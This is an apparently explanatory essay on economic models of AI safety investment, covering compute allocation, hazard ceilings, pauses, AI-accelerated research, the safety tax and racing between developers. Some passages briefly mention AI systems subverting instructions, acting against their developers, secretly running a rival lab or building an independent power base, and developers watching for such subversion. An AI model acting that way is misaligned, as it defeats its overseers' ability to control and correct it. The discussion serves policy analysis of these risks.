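Gan supposes that a regulator promises that the hazard rate will never exceed 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies, and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late. The 12-month limit is based on the AI Futures Project's estimate that a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped. The model represents the rival only by this fixed deadline. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models laboratories that compete with one another.

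The final model has a state risk of 2.82 a month before any safety knowledge, so meeting the ceiling takes the 5.8 halvings mentioned earlier, or about 4.05 units of S. Slowing down does not reduce this risk, which comes from having the model at all. If all compute goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the laboratory needs at least 17.2 months of learning at the maximum rate. The deadline allows 18 + 12 = 30 months. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan's fitted value, 30 months is too short, and no rule could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

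Those 17.2 months leave no compute for building the final model. Gan's solution is for the laboratory to put all its compute into safety research for the first 12 months. By then it has four times as many chips, so it can follow its original 18-month development path with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 and use the other 87.5 percent for safety research. Every level of capability arrives 12 months later than on the original path.

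At the fitted productivity, the laboratory gains 2.8 units of S in the first year and 4.0 during the replay. It needs 4.74 units, which is slightly more than the minimum above. Development at full pace adds a transition risk as large as the state risk, and cancelling it takes one more halving. Under the policy, both promises therefore hold if safety productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. At that threshold, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed baseline. At the fitted productivity, it is 2 percent.

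Customers get nothing for 30 months under this policy. Gan puts the loss at 13 percent of the value of five years of service, a figure that is small only because compute grows so fast that the later years dominate the total. A real company would also need someone to pay for its chips in the meantime, and the model does not include financing. A regulator who was sure that productivity was no lower than the fitted value could use a version that takes less from customers. The laboratory would learn for 7.5 months and then give customers 39 percent of its compute during the replay. Customers would lose about half the value of the first two years but only 4.1 percent over five, and the risk would again be 8 percent.

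The ceiling accounts for little of these results. A laboratory could develop at full speed until the hazard rate reaches the ceiling, then slow just enough to stay there and move the freed compute into safety research. It would still keep both promises at the fitted productivity, but the probability of catastrophe would be about 65 percent. It would reach the ceiling after 13 months with a cumulative hazard of 0.20, and the next 17 months at the ceiling would add 0.83. A laboratory that begins with safety research reaches the ceiling only at the last moment, if at all. A monthly limit is therefore a poor guide to total risk, and a regulator who cares about the total also needs to control when the safety research happens.

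### Who gives up the compute

More compute for safety research has to come from customers or from capability research. Gan compares the two by the value of the services customers lose. In the main case, the regulator allows customers to lose services worth up to 11.5 percent of what they would have received over the 18 months. If the laboratory keeps capability research at 50 percent of compute throughout, this limit lets it cut the customers' share from 45 to 35 percent and raise the safety share from 5 to 15 percent. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent without delaying any level of capability.

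Each percentage point of compute taken from capability research delays the end of the period by 0.11 months. Safety knowledge then has longer to build up before the laboratory reaches each level of capability, but the laboratory also spends longer exposed to the state risk of each level. In the baseline, the first effect is much larger, so a point taken from capability research removes 25 percent more hazard than a point taken from customers.

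Customers also lose from the delay because they wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research no longer needs once the period ends. How much they lose by waiting for that compute depends on how much of it they can use. The table follows from Gan's figures for one additional percentage point of safety compute.

| Source of the extra point | Fall in cumulative hazard | Services lost (share of the 18-month total) | Hazard removed per 1% of services |
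|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 1.3% | 0.026 |
| Capability research, if customers later get 95% of compute | 0.041 | 2.1% | 0.019 |
| Capability research, if customers later get 45% | 0.041 | 1.2% | 0.035 |

Taking extra safety compute from customers is as good as taking it from capability research when customers will receive 63.5 percent of compute after the period ends. If they will receive more than that, they are better off giving up some compute now because finishing on time is worth so much to them. If they will receive less, the extra compute should come from capability research because delay does them little harm.

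Stating the threshold to three digits greatly overstates its certainty, because it depends on how the value of services rises with their quantity. Gan assumes that value rises with the square root of quantity. If it rises with the fourth root, the threshold is 240 percent, so capability research is always the cheaper source. If it rises with the power of 0.75, the threshold drops to 43 percent. Short-run estimates of how demand for AI responds to price suggest that the value of extra services diminishes quickly, which favours taking the compute from capability research. A larger starting share of capability research also favours this, because each point taken then causes less delay. Above a share of 64 percent, research is the cheaper source regardless of how much customers can use. Anthropic spent at least 73 percent of its compute budget in the first half of 2026 on uses other than serving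 paying customers, and Gan concludes from these accounts that its extra safety compute should come from capability research. But the 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so the true research share may be below 64 percent.

At this budget, the timing of safety research matters far more than the source of the compute. Suppose the laboratory starts with more than a third of its compute in safety research and lowers the share in steps, back to 5 percent after 15 months. Capability research keeps its 50 percent, and customers lose no more in total than under the constant split, but the probability of catastrophe falls to 51 percent instead of 58. Allowing cuts to capability research as well lowers the probability by less than one further percentage point. In the milder case, the probability falls from 25 to 16 percent with a constant split and to 14 percent with early safety research.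 Cuts to capability research matter more when the regulator allows customers to lose much more, because the last chips taken from customers are the most valuable to them.

### Why safety research should come early

Gan derives a condition for the best ratio of safety compute to customer compute, s/i, at dates when neither is at a limit. Its growth rate is

2 · (growth rate of σ) − 2 · (hazard rate)/(hazard still to come) − G + 2r − μ · dF/dt.

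G is the growth rate of compute, r is the discount rate, and μ · dF/dt is the growth rate of service quality. In the baseline σ is constant, so the first term is zero. The second term is negative because knowledge protects only against future hazard, and less of that remains each month. Growth in compute and quality also lowers the ratio, since 1 percent of the laboratory's compute serves customers far better at the end of the period than at the start. Discounting raises the ratio, but only slightly at 3 percent a year. Compute growth net of discounting alone lowers the ratio by 10.5 percent a month.

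This is the opposite of what the growth models predict, because Gan's service budget gives a unit of service the same weight at every date, apart from the small discount. Unlike consumers in the growth models, the customers in Gan's model do not become sated as they get richer. If people made rich by AI will care less about having more AI services, the case for early spending is weaker.

The assumption that learning depends on the share of compute, not the amount, also favours early research. If the share stays the same, this assumption makes a chip in safety research eight times as productive at the start as at the end. Gan shows that the G term drops out if the part of learning that needs compute instead grows with the square root of the amount. With capability research at its usual speed, the quality term alone still lowers the ratio by more than 2 percent a month after discounting, so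 early research remains better, though by a smaller margin. Later research would be better only if safety productivity rose more than threefold over the period as models improved.

Gan calculates the value of a one-month pause as the hazard that the month's learning removes from the rest of the path, minus the hazard of waiting. At the start, learning at the usual rate removes 0.119 and waiting adds 0.002. By month 15.9, about two thirds of the hazard still lies ahead, but the existing model has become so dangerous that waiting adds 0.08, as much as the learning removes. After that, a pause with the usual share of research compute in safety raises the total risk. A one-year pause at the start, with all research compute in safety and the path replayed afterward, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent.

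### Slower progress, fading knowledge and lasting danger

Gan reruns both analyses with a period of 36 months, refitted to the same probabilities. With the longer period, learning first and replaying works if safety productivity is at least 0.59 times the fitted value, down from 0.69, and the risk at that level is 7 percent. However, customers lose much more, 43 percent of the five-year value, because they wait four years for any service. The threshold between customers and capability research falls only slightly, from 63.5 to 60.9 percent. Early safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe to 25 percent instead of 51, because the laboratory has twice as long to learn.

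The results are less secure if safety knowledge loses value. A method for detecting deception in a weak model may fail on a strong one. When half of the knowledge fades over the period, learning first and replaying needs 1.07 times the fitted productivity, so it no longer keeps both promises at the fitted value. Another policy might still do so, because Gan's calculations rule that out only below 0.49 times the fitted value. A year's pause at the start lowers the risk to 31 percent, compared with 15 percent without fading. Starting early is still almost optimal, because delaying the pause to the best date, month 2, gains only 0.03 percentage points. If progress is also slow, the best date is month 21, but waiting until then gains only about one point.

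The baseline assumes that all danger ends with the period, on the theory that a very capable AI still under control can help align its successors. This may be the most optimistic assumption in the model. Suppose instead that the final model's state risk continues afterwards and declines only as the laboratory keeps learning at its usual rate. If the 75 percent risk covers only the 18 months, the later danger raises the total risk at full speed to 99.98 percent. Under Gan's formula for this case, the risk from learning first and replaying rises from 8 to about 39 percent at the lowest productivity for which that policy works, and from 2 to about 5 percent at the fitted productivity. The increase is smaller at the fitted productivity because the laboratory enters the later period with much more knowledge. A regulator who expects danger to continue after the period should therefore want a larger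 stock of safety knowledge than the ceiling requires.

The 75 percent risk could instead cover both the 18 months and the later danger. Gan assumes this when comparing rules that each delay development by up to 12 months. Developing at full speed carries a 75 percent risk in every column of the table.

| Rule | Baseline | Safety research a quarter as productive | Half of knowledge fades | Danger continues |
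|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research limited to 7.7% of compute, safety raised to 25% | 16% | 60% | 28% | 11% |
| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | 20% | 54% | 33% | 20% |
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | 63% | 69% | 66% | 63% |
| Ceiling on the hazard rate | 65% | over 99% | 77% | 23% |
| AI research only with older models | 68% | 87% | 75% | 45% |

The rules in the first two rows put much more compute into safety research early on and do well in every version. The ceiling and the rule about older models delay development mostly near the end. If safety research is weak, these two rules make the laboratory spend the extra year with its most dangerous models without learning enough to offset the added danger, so the risk is higher than at full speed. If danger continues after development ends, what the laboratory learns late lowers risk throughout the later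 period, and these two rules perform much better than they do in the baseline.

If safety research achieved nothing, delay could raise or lower the risk. Limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of compute would raise it from 75 to 80 percent, because the laboratory would spend longer at every level. A year's pause at the start would instead lower it to 70 percent, because compute would keep growing during the pause and the laboratory would then pass through the dangerous levels faster. This benefit assumes that each step is no riskier when taken quickly. If rapid progress makes steps more dangerous, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case with ζ above 1, the pause could raise the risk.

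The AI Futures Project disagrees with the early timing that Gan derives from its own example. It says that a constant limit on research compute gains most of its extra time at low levels of capability, and it would rather slow down late, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems are clever enough to help with alignment. Gan's model already includes the greater danger, but this is not enough to make late pauses better. The baseline omits the help from cleverer AI systems, because σ stays at 0.086 however capable they become.

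## How capability and safety research change each other's returns

Capability and safety research are complements when more of one raises what an extra unit of the other achieves, and substitutes when more of one lowers it. Gan's baseline assumes no such effect, so a month of safety research teaches a laboratory as much when its models are weak as when they are strong. But the two might be complements, because a stronger model could do much of the safety research itself, or substitutes, because a stronger model could hide its faults so well that older methods stop working.

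Whether capability raises or lowers the return to safety research can depend on how that return is measured. Suppose the hazard rate is 1 percent a month with a weak system and 8 percent with a strong one, and safety research adds 0.693 to S, which halves the hazard rate. The research removes half a percentage point in the first case and four points in the second. Capability and safety are therefore complements in percentage points, but only because the strong system leaves more danger to remove, since the research adds the same amount to S in both cases. Capability makes safety research more productive only if the same research effort adds more to S as capability rises.

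When capability and safety work contribute to a single outcome, each changes the other's return by the same amount. Suppose a weak system is worth 10 and a strong one 20, either is worth nothing if a catastrophe happens, and safety work raises the chance of avoiding one from 80 to 90 percent. Safety work then adds 1 to the expected value of the weak system and 2 to that of the strong one, so having the strong system raises the return to safety work by 1. Moving from the weak system to the strong one adds 8 without the safety work and 9 with it, so safety work also raises the return to capability work by 1. The effects on research productivity can be unequal, since capability could greatly speed up safety research while safety research did nothing for capability, or the reverse.

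### Does AI research feed on itself?

How much AI can speed up safety research depends partly on how much it speeds up research in general, and most of the evidence on that is about capability research. A common test is whether doubling the research effort on algorithms, with the number of chips fixed, at least doubles the algorithms' quality. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains this test for general readers.

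This is the earlier condition for acceleration, φ + λ > 1, in another form. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. In steady growth, r equals λ/(1 − φ), which exceeds 1 exactly when φ + λ > 1. r is easier to estimate than the exponents because it is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that on tasks AI can already do, the work it does per unit of compute has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at the leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1.07, so each doubling of effort, measured by staff, has made AI about 2.1 times as efficient. Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates by Erdil and colleagues (2024), Eth and Davidson (2025), Davidson and Houlden (2025), and Ho and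 Whitfill (2025).

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
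| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |

Four of the six ranges include values above and below 1, and the data on efficiency are poor. Tadepalli pools four estimates of efficiency growth. One, based on the prices of open models, implies that better software cuts the price of a given level of performance by a factor of 3.2 each year. In another, improvements that work at every scale raise efficiency by only about 9 percent a year.

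Tadepalli argues that efficiency is not enough in any case, because no number of cheap copies can replace a person on a task that AI can't do. Let α be the share of research tasks that AI can do, L the number of human researchers, and ε the ease with which one task can substitute for another. Even with unlimited compute, research effort cannot exceed

L · (1 − α)^(−1/(1−ε)).

At ε = 0.61, which Tadepalli takes from *GATE*, automating half of the tasks raises effort at most sixfold. Acceleration therefore also requires α, the share of tasks automated, to rise fast enough. A rise in α alone is not enough, because it spreads a fixed supply of automated researchers over more tasks.

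Nobody has a full list of research tasks, so Tadepalli infers the growth of α from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long they take a person. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that previously needed a person. Excluding the part due to growing compute, the return on this side is 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22), so efficiency is the likelier obstacle.

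Tadepalli then draws all the inputs at random 200,000 times. Both returns exceed 1 in 49 percent of the draws, but Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress accelerate, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

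Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback is now. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. To sustain the next doubling, those points must roughly double research productivity, so each point must raise it by about 15 percent. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive. Capability had risen about 16 points since early 2025, so the reported gain is 9 percent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overstated it. The feedback was therefore at most a little over half as strong as acceleration requires.

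The two results are compatible because Tadepalli examines what happens after AI has taken over a growing share of research, while Cunningham and colleagues measure how much an extra point of capability has helped so far, and expect the effect to grow. They cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had risen a hundredfold in six months.

A feedback loop that is strong at first can still run into limits. According to 80,000 Hours, Tom Davidson estimated in March 2025 that automation would most likely compress three years of AI progress, and possibly as many as ten, into one year.

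### The dispute over compute

Automated researchers need chips to run on and chips for their experiments. If experiments are the bottleneck, a tenfold increase in researchers may only lengthen the queue for chips. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other preparatory work, and 10 percent to the final training of its models.

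Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate how well research labour can replace compute and get opposite answers from two versions of their model. In the baseline, the two are strong substitutes, so automated researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. When they account for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity of substitution falls to about zero, and adding researchers achieves nothing without more compute. Which result applies depends on whether a laboratory can learn from small experiments what will work in a large model. Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute, so the 49 percent figure assumes that a shortage of it would not hold back research.

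Better algorithms may also need larger training runs before they are of any use. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula

C = min(A, T) · T,

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, and raising it to 1,000 adds nothing more. They also point out that past research may have favoured algorithms for large training runs because laboratories expected to have more compute each year. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for different ones.

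### Does safety research share the speedup?

A shortage of compute for experiments could help safety research catch up if safety researchers can learn enough from small models while capability research needs large ones, but other considerations favour capability. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) says that no one can currently measure how automating AI R&D affects capability relative to safety. It proposes that companies track, among other things, how researchers divide their time and how often AI systems subvert their instructions.

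Cunningham and colleagues think AI is likely to accelerate first in a narrow range of abilities where results are easy to check, such as making an algorithm run faster. Capability research consists largely of such work. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt expects that good numerical targets will be easier to design for capability than for safety. He adds that recognising a safer direction may take philosophical competence that capability research does not require. He expects the difference to fade once AI systems can design good targets for safety too.

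A small difference in the share of tasks that AI can do could have a large effect. Suppose AI does 90 percent of the tasks in capability research but only half of those in safety research. Under Tadepalli's formula, unlimited compute could increase capability effort up to about 370-fold, but safety effort only sixfold. If tasks cannot substitute for one another at all, the limits are tenfold and twofold. Safety research would be much faster than before but would still fall behind capability research.

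The speedup may also vary across safety problems. When experiments need few resources and their results are easy to measure, AI agents can try many methods and keep the best, so safety productivity could rise quickly with capability. When results are hard to measure, researchers have to judge in advance which projects are worth doing, and more capable models may not be much better at that.

A hypothetical example shows how much such judgment can matter. Suppose a laboratory has a hundred pairs of projects, only one project in each pair would work, and it has the resources to try only one per pair. It would find about 50 useful projects by flipping a coin, about 60 by using a model that is right 60 percent of the time, and about 80 by asking an expert who is right 80 percent of the time. If trials take few enough resources that the laboratory can try both projects in every pair and measure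 the results, it finds all 100 without any such judgment.

Such trials help least with the most serious dangers. It is hard to measure whether a very capable system would act against its developers once it could succeed, and a wrong choice of method might go unnoticed for years. Results from small models also may not carry over to large ones.

Fast progress on measurable failures could still change the timing of safety research. In Gan's model, postponing it can make sense only if safety productivity more than triples over the 18 months. If productivity rises in proportion to research effort, Tadepalli's formula implies that AI would have to take over at least 36 percent of safety tasks in that time, or 68 percent if tasks cannot substitute for one another. That is plausible on current trends. These shares are minimums because the formula assumes unlimited compute and Gan's condition is necessary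 but not sufficient.

A rise in productivity does not lower risk if it only delays the same learning. Gan tests a threefold rise that leaves total knowledge at the end of the period unchanged. The chance of catastrophe at full speed rises from 75 to 78 percent, because the laboratory knows less when it reaches most of the dangerous levels. In a more hopeful variant, the part of learning that uses compute grows with the square root of the amount of compute, not just with its share. This would fit a world where AI agents do the research and more chips mean more agents. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 59 percent with no change in how the laboratory divides its chips.

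### How much safety does each level of capability need?

Advances in capability change the problems safety research has to solve as well as the tools it can use. Cotton-Barratt distinguishes problems that people solve once from problems that keep growing with the technology. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, and fire-resistant materials protect buildings much larger than those their inventors had in mind. Computer security is a problem of the second kind, because each new layer of software gives attackers something new to exploit. Many problems combine the two, requiring a lot of work at first and a little afterward.

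He represents all of them with a curve that shows the total safety investment required by the time capability reaches a given level. The curve flattens for a problem that people solve once and keeps rising for a continuing one. The safety tax, as he and others call it, is the required safety investment divided by the capability investment made so far. The following invented figures show how the tax can peak even though the required total never falls.

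| Stage of the technology | Total spent on capability so far | Total safety spending needed by then | Required safety tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | $10 billion | $0.5 billion | 5% |
| Middle | $100 billion | $30 billion | 30% |
| Late | $1,000 billion | $60 billion | 6% |

A society that always spends a tenth as much on safety as on capability is safe early and late but has only a third of what it needs in the middle. To be safe throughout, it must spend $29.5 billion on safety while it spends the next $90 billion on capability, or about 33 cents per dollar. After that, 3 cents per dollar is enough. A regulator who looked only at the average over the whole history of the technology, about 6 percent, would not see that one period requires much more.

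Because no amount of spending makes a technology perfectly safe, Cotton-Barratt suggests drawing one curve for each level of risk people might accept. The curves lie close together when people understand the problem and need only extra safety margins, but far apart when nobody knows how hard the problem is, which he thinks may be the case for AI.

He expects the tax for AI to peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, because they are already strong enough to do great harm and AI may have automated capability research well before safety research. Systems about as clever as people would struggle to build an independent base of power or run a rival laboratory in secret, and their developers would be looking for signs of subversion. By the time systems are vastly superintelligent, earlier systems should have worked out much of the theory of how to build a safe mind, so little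 extra supervision would be needed. A better understanding of the dangers would also make it easier for governments and companies to agree on precautions.

Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that uneven automation could just as easily put safety research ahead. A new way of building AI could also make earlier methods obsolete just when he expects the tax to fall. The late decline he predicts in the tax also depends on superintelligent systems being good at questions that nobody can settle by experiment. One reader who replied to him put the chance of philosophical competence by default at only 30 to 40 percent, arguing that current models do best where answers are clearly right or wrong.

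Gan's model contains both kinds of problem. In the baseline, a unit of safety knowledge protects equally well at every later level of capability, like the solution to a problem that only has to be solved once. If an initial stock of safety knowledge instead loses half its protection by the end of the period, the chance of catastrophe at full speed rises from 75 to 87 percent. Capability progress is then partly a substitute for past safety research, because each advance undoes some of what that research achieved.

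What to do now depends partly on where the tax peaks. Cotton-Barratt would keep working on the dangers of early systems, because they come first and nobody can deal with them later. He would also like political preparation for a period when the required tax is high, and faster development of AI applications that help people coordinate or do safety research. These applications lower the tax or make it easier to meet, so in his view some capability work is among the best ways to improve safety.

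### When safety research speeds up capability

Safety research can in turn advance capability. A method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully, for example, also makes it a better assistant. Gan represents this spillover by letting each chip in safety research contribute as much to capability as a fifth of a chip in capability research. The speed of development at a given date and level of capability is then multiplied by

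√[(x + 0.2s)/(x₀ + 0.2s₀)],

where x and s are the shares of compute in capability and safety research, and x₀ and s₀ are their usual values of 50 and 5 percent.

Suppose a regulator raises the safety share to 14.5 percent by reducing the share for customers, and leaves capability research at 50 percent. The spillover from safety research makes development about 1.8 percent faster, so the laboratory finishes about six days early. If nothing else changes, the chance of catastrophe is 58.7 percent, compared with 58.1 percent without the spillover, because each dangerous level arrives a little sooner.

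However, customers do get better models sooner, along with the compute that capability research no longer needs at the end. By Gan's formulas, these gains restore roughly a third of the services they gave up. Rules that exceeded the regulator's service budget now fit within it, and a regulator who knows about the spillover can move still more compute into safety research. The chance of catastrophe then falls to about 53 percent. In this model, the spillover lowers risk overall only if the regulator uses the extra room in its budget.

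A regulator may have to fix the rule before knowing whether there is a spillover. Gan considers 13 possible safety technologies and requires a rule that stays within budget under all of them. Without spillovers, the burden on customers doesn't depend on how well safety research works, so the regulator knows in advance which rules fit the budget. The same rule is also nearly the best under all ten technologies without spillovers. At the usual budget, not knowing which of these technologies is the true one raises risk by at most 0.15 percentage points. With a spillover, not knowing the technology raises risk by up to 5.9 points if customers can use all the compute freed at the end. Learning whether a spillover exists would eliminate that increase, but learning whether safety research is unusually weak would not reduce it.

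Safety productivity still matters. If safety research is a quarter as productive as in the baseline, the chance of catastrophe is 97 percent even with the best rule the budget allows. Better information about productivity has little value in Gan's exercise because it would hardly change the choice among these rules, all of which do badly. It might be very valuable to a regulator who could also choose a longer delay.

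Spillovers also make a required safety share hard to enforce. A laboratory could meet the requirement with little sacrifice by counting its most commercially useful safety work as safety research. Gan notes that Anthropic's figures for safety compute are based on best-effort labels for a single week, and that the company's accounts do not break down compute by workload.

A similar trade-off appears inside a single AI model. Robin Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, starts from the hypothesis that a model represents safety and each capability as directions in a space of many dimensions. Training shifts the model's internal state by a limited distance B. If θ is the angle between the safety direction and a capability direction, the largest safety gain that is possible together with a capability change ΔC is

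ΔC · cos θ + sin θ · √(B² − ΔC²).

At 90 degrees, the largest possible safety gain is B, and it leaves capability unchanged. At 60 degrees, the training that does most for safety also raises capability by half of B, so safety and capability are complements. At 120 degrees, the training that does most for safety lowers capability by half of B. In either of the last two cases, training that leaves capability unchanged can achieve about 87 percent of the largest safety gain.

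Young defines the "alignment tax rate" for a single capability as cos² θ, where θ is the angle between the safety and capability directions. The rate is 0.25 at both 60 and 120 degrees, so it measures how closely safety and capability are linked but not whether a gain in one helps or harms the other. Young shows separately that a capability gain can improve safety when the two directions roughly agree.

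The theory also predicts that some conflicts shrink as models grow. With 100 capabilities unrelated to safety, accidental overlap gives an expected tax rate of about 0.1 in a space of 1,000 dimensions and 0.01 in one of 10,000. Overlap that comes from the tasks themselves remains at any model size. These predictions rest on assumptions about geometry and concern the effect of one round of training on one model, not how much a month of safety research will help capability research.

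### What people learn from using a technology

People often discover a technology's faults by using it, so holding back capability can also hold back safety knowledge. Gan contrasts two economic studies of how learning about risks affects the best pace of adoption. In Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), society learns about the risks over time, and gradual adoption is best. Joshua Gans (2025), a different economist from Gan, finds that learning from adoption itself generally favours faster adoption.

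An example shows why the source of learning matters. A new technology has a 20 percent chance of being harmful. In full use, it yields a benefit of 1 a year if it is harmless and a loss of 6 a year if it is harmful, so the expected loss is 0.4 a year. Society can use it for a first year and then for ten more.

If researchers will learn during the first year whether the technology is harmful, even if no one uses it, society should wait. Waiting avoids the expected first-year loss of 0.4 and still brings the later benefits, which are worth 8 on average because the technology has a four-in-five chance of being harmless. If only full use can reveal whether the technology is harmful, society should start at once, because the expected later benefits of 8 exceed the first-year loss by 7.6.

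This assumes that society can stop using a harmful technology. If the technology, once in use, keeps doing damage for all eleven years, starting has an expected loss of 4.4, and society should not start unless it can learn some other way. Learning from use is therefore a strong argument for releasing systems whose failures are small and reversible, but a weak one for systems whose first serious failure could be a catastrophe that leaves nobody to apply the lesson.

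Releasing the technology to only some customers may provide the same information with less risk. If a trial with a tenth of customers reveals just as much, the first year's expected loss drops from 0.4 to 0.04. A wide release is worth the added danger only to the extent that it reveals faults a small trial would miss, such as rare failures or harms that appear when many systems interact.

Half of the learning in Gan's baseline comes from models in use, so the assumption matters there too. If that share is three quarters instead, extra safety compute achieves less, while slowing capability research gives staff more time to learn from the models they have. Taking the extra safety compute from capability research then sacrifices less than taking it from customers, as long as customers will end up with less than 75 percent of all compute. In the baseline, that threshold is 63.5 percent. If the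 share is nine tenths, taking the compute from capability research always sacrifices less.

Gan's formula probably understates the case for leaving customers their compute, though, because it assumes that staff learn just as much from models in use even when the laboratory takes most of that compute away. In reality, fewer users would reveal fewer faults. If a laboratory stopped serving customers for 30 months, as in Gan's policy of learning first and building later, it would need another way to learn what it had been learning from them.

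## Competition between developers, played once or over time

A laboratory that followed Gan's policy of learning first and building later would also leave the market to its rivals for 30 months. Gan's model includes only one laboratory, so it cannot show whether a laboratory with competitors would choose that policy. Researchers use models of races to study this question. In the oldest models, all developers choose how careful to be once, at the same time. In some newer ones, they can revise that choice at any time and respond to one another.

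### A race with a single move

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most of this literature builds on. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values a disaster at 0, its own success at 1, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

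Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s · e. The cost is an extra disaster risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. In a Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice, the two sides balance:

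s · e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

When μ and enmity (e) both equal 1, two teams choose a safety level of s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. If e is only 0.5, two teams choose complete safety.

### More rivals and a fixed pool of resources

Safety slows these teams down but costs them no money. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead gives each firm a limited budget to divide between speed and safety. The firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of being first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down. When more firms split a fixed industry budget, they spend a larger share of it on speed.

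A toy version, with simpler formulas than theirs, shows how this can happen. Let n firms share the industry's budget equally, and let each spend a fraction s of its part on safety. A firm's chance of being first is its share of all spending on speed, and the winner's AI is safe with probability s. Success is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others, while a catastrophe costs every firm D. In equilibrium,

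s/(1 − s) = (1 + D) · n/(n − 1).

A firm that moves money into speed can raise its chance of winning only by lowering its rivals' chances. When there are more rivals, their combined chance of winning is larger, so the firm has more to gain and a stronger incentive to move the money. In the table, D = 1, which means each firm's loss from a catastrophe equals the value of the prize.

| Number of firms | Budget spent on safety | Chance of catastrophe | Expected payoff of each firm | Payoff of a firm that quits alone |
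|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 20% | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 0 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 71% | 29% | −0.14 | −0.29 |
| 10 | 69% | 31% | −0.24 | −0.31 |

With five firms, each would prefer that nobody built AGI, but none quits, because a firm that left would lose its chance at the prize and still suffer from any catastrophe the other four caused. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical market size of this kind in their own model. Below it, firms expect to gain from reaching AGI, and above it they race even though they expect to lose. In the toy version the critical size is 2 + 1/D, which is three firms at D = 1 and twelve if the harm to a firm from a catastrophe is only a tenth of the prize. An article from the policy school where two of them work, UChicago Harris (2026), suggests that this could explain why some heads of AI companies warn of the dangers and call for regulation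 while investing billions in development. Rules that bind everyone would relieve each company of the pressure to keep up.

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of doom depends on the same cutoff in market size. Below it, more resources lower the risk because firms spend part of the extra money on safety, while above it they raise the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with two or three developers and reduce it in one with ten.

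The 2025 paper *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a more extreme version of racing at a loss. In its model, every player suffers equally from a catastrophe, so the risk cancels out when a player decides when to deploy, and even an enormous catastrophe deters nobody. The risk cancels out only if a player's own decision doesn't change it. But in the toy version, a careful winner is less dangerous than a careless one, so a larger D makes firms spend more on safety.

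The number of firms can also work in the other direction. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that two rivals are usually the worst case. Every firm in this earlier model ends up with a product, and a catastrophe happens if the least restrained product crosses an unknown threshold. A firm that is stricter than its loosest rival loses business without making anyone safer. All firms therefore settle on the same degree of restraint, and the firm that values winning most determines what it is. The temptation to loosen a little further than the others is proportional to

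(N − 1)π/[N(N + π)],

where N is the number of firms and π is the value of winning relative to the damage from a catastrophe. At π = 0.5 this comes to 0.100 for two firms, 0.095 for three and 0.043 for ten. Two is the worst number whenever winning is worth less than a catastrophe would cost.

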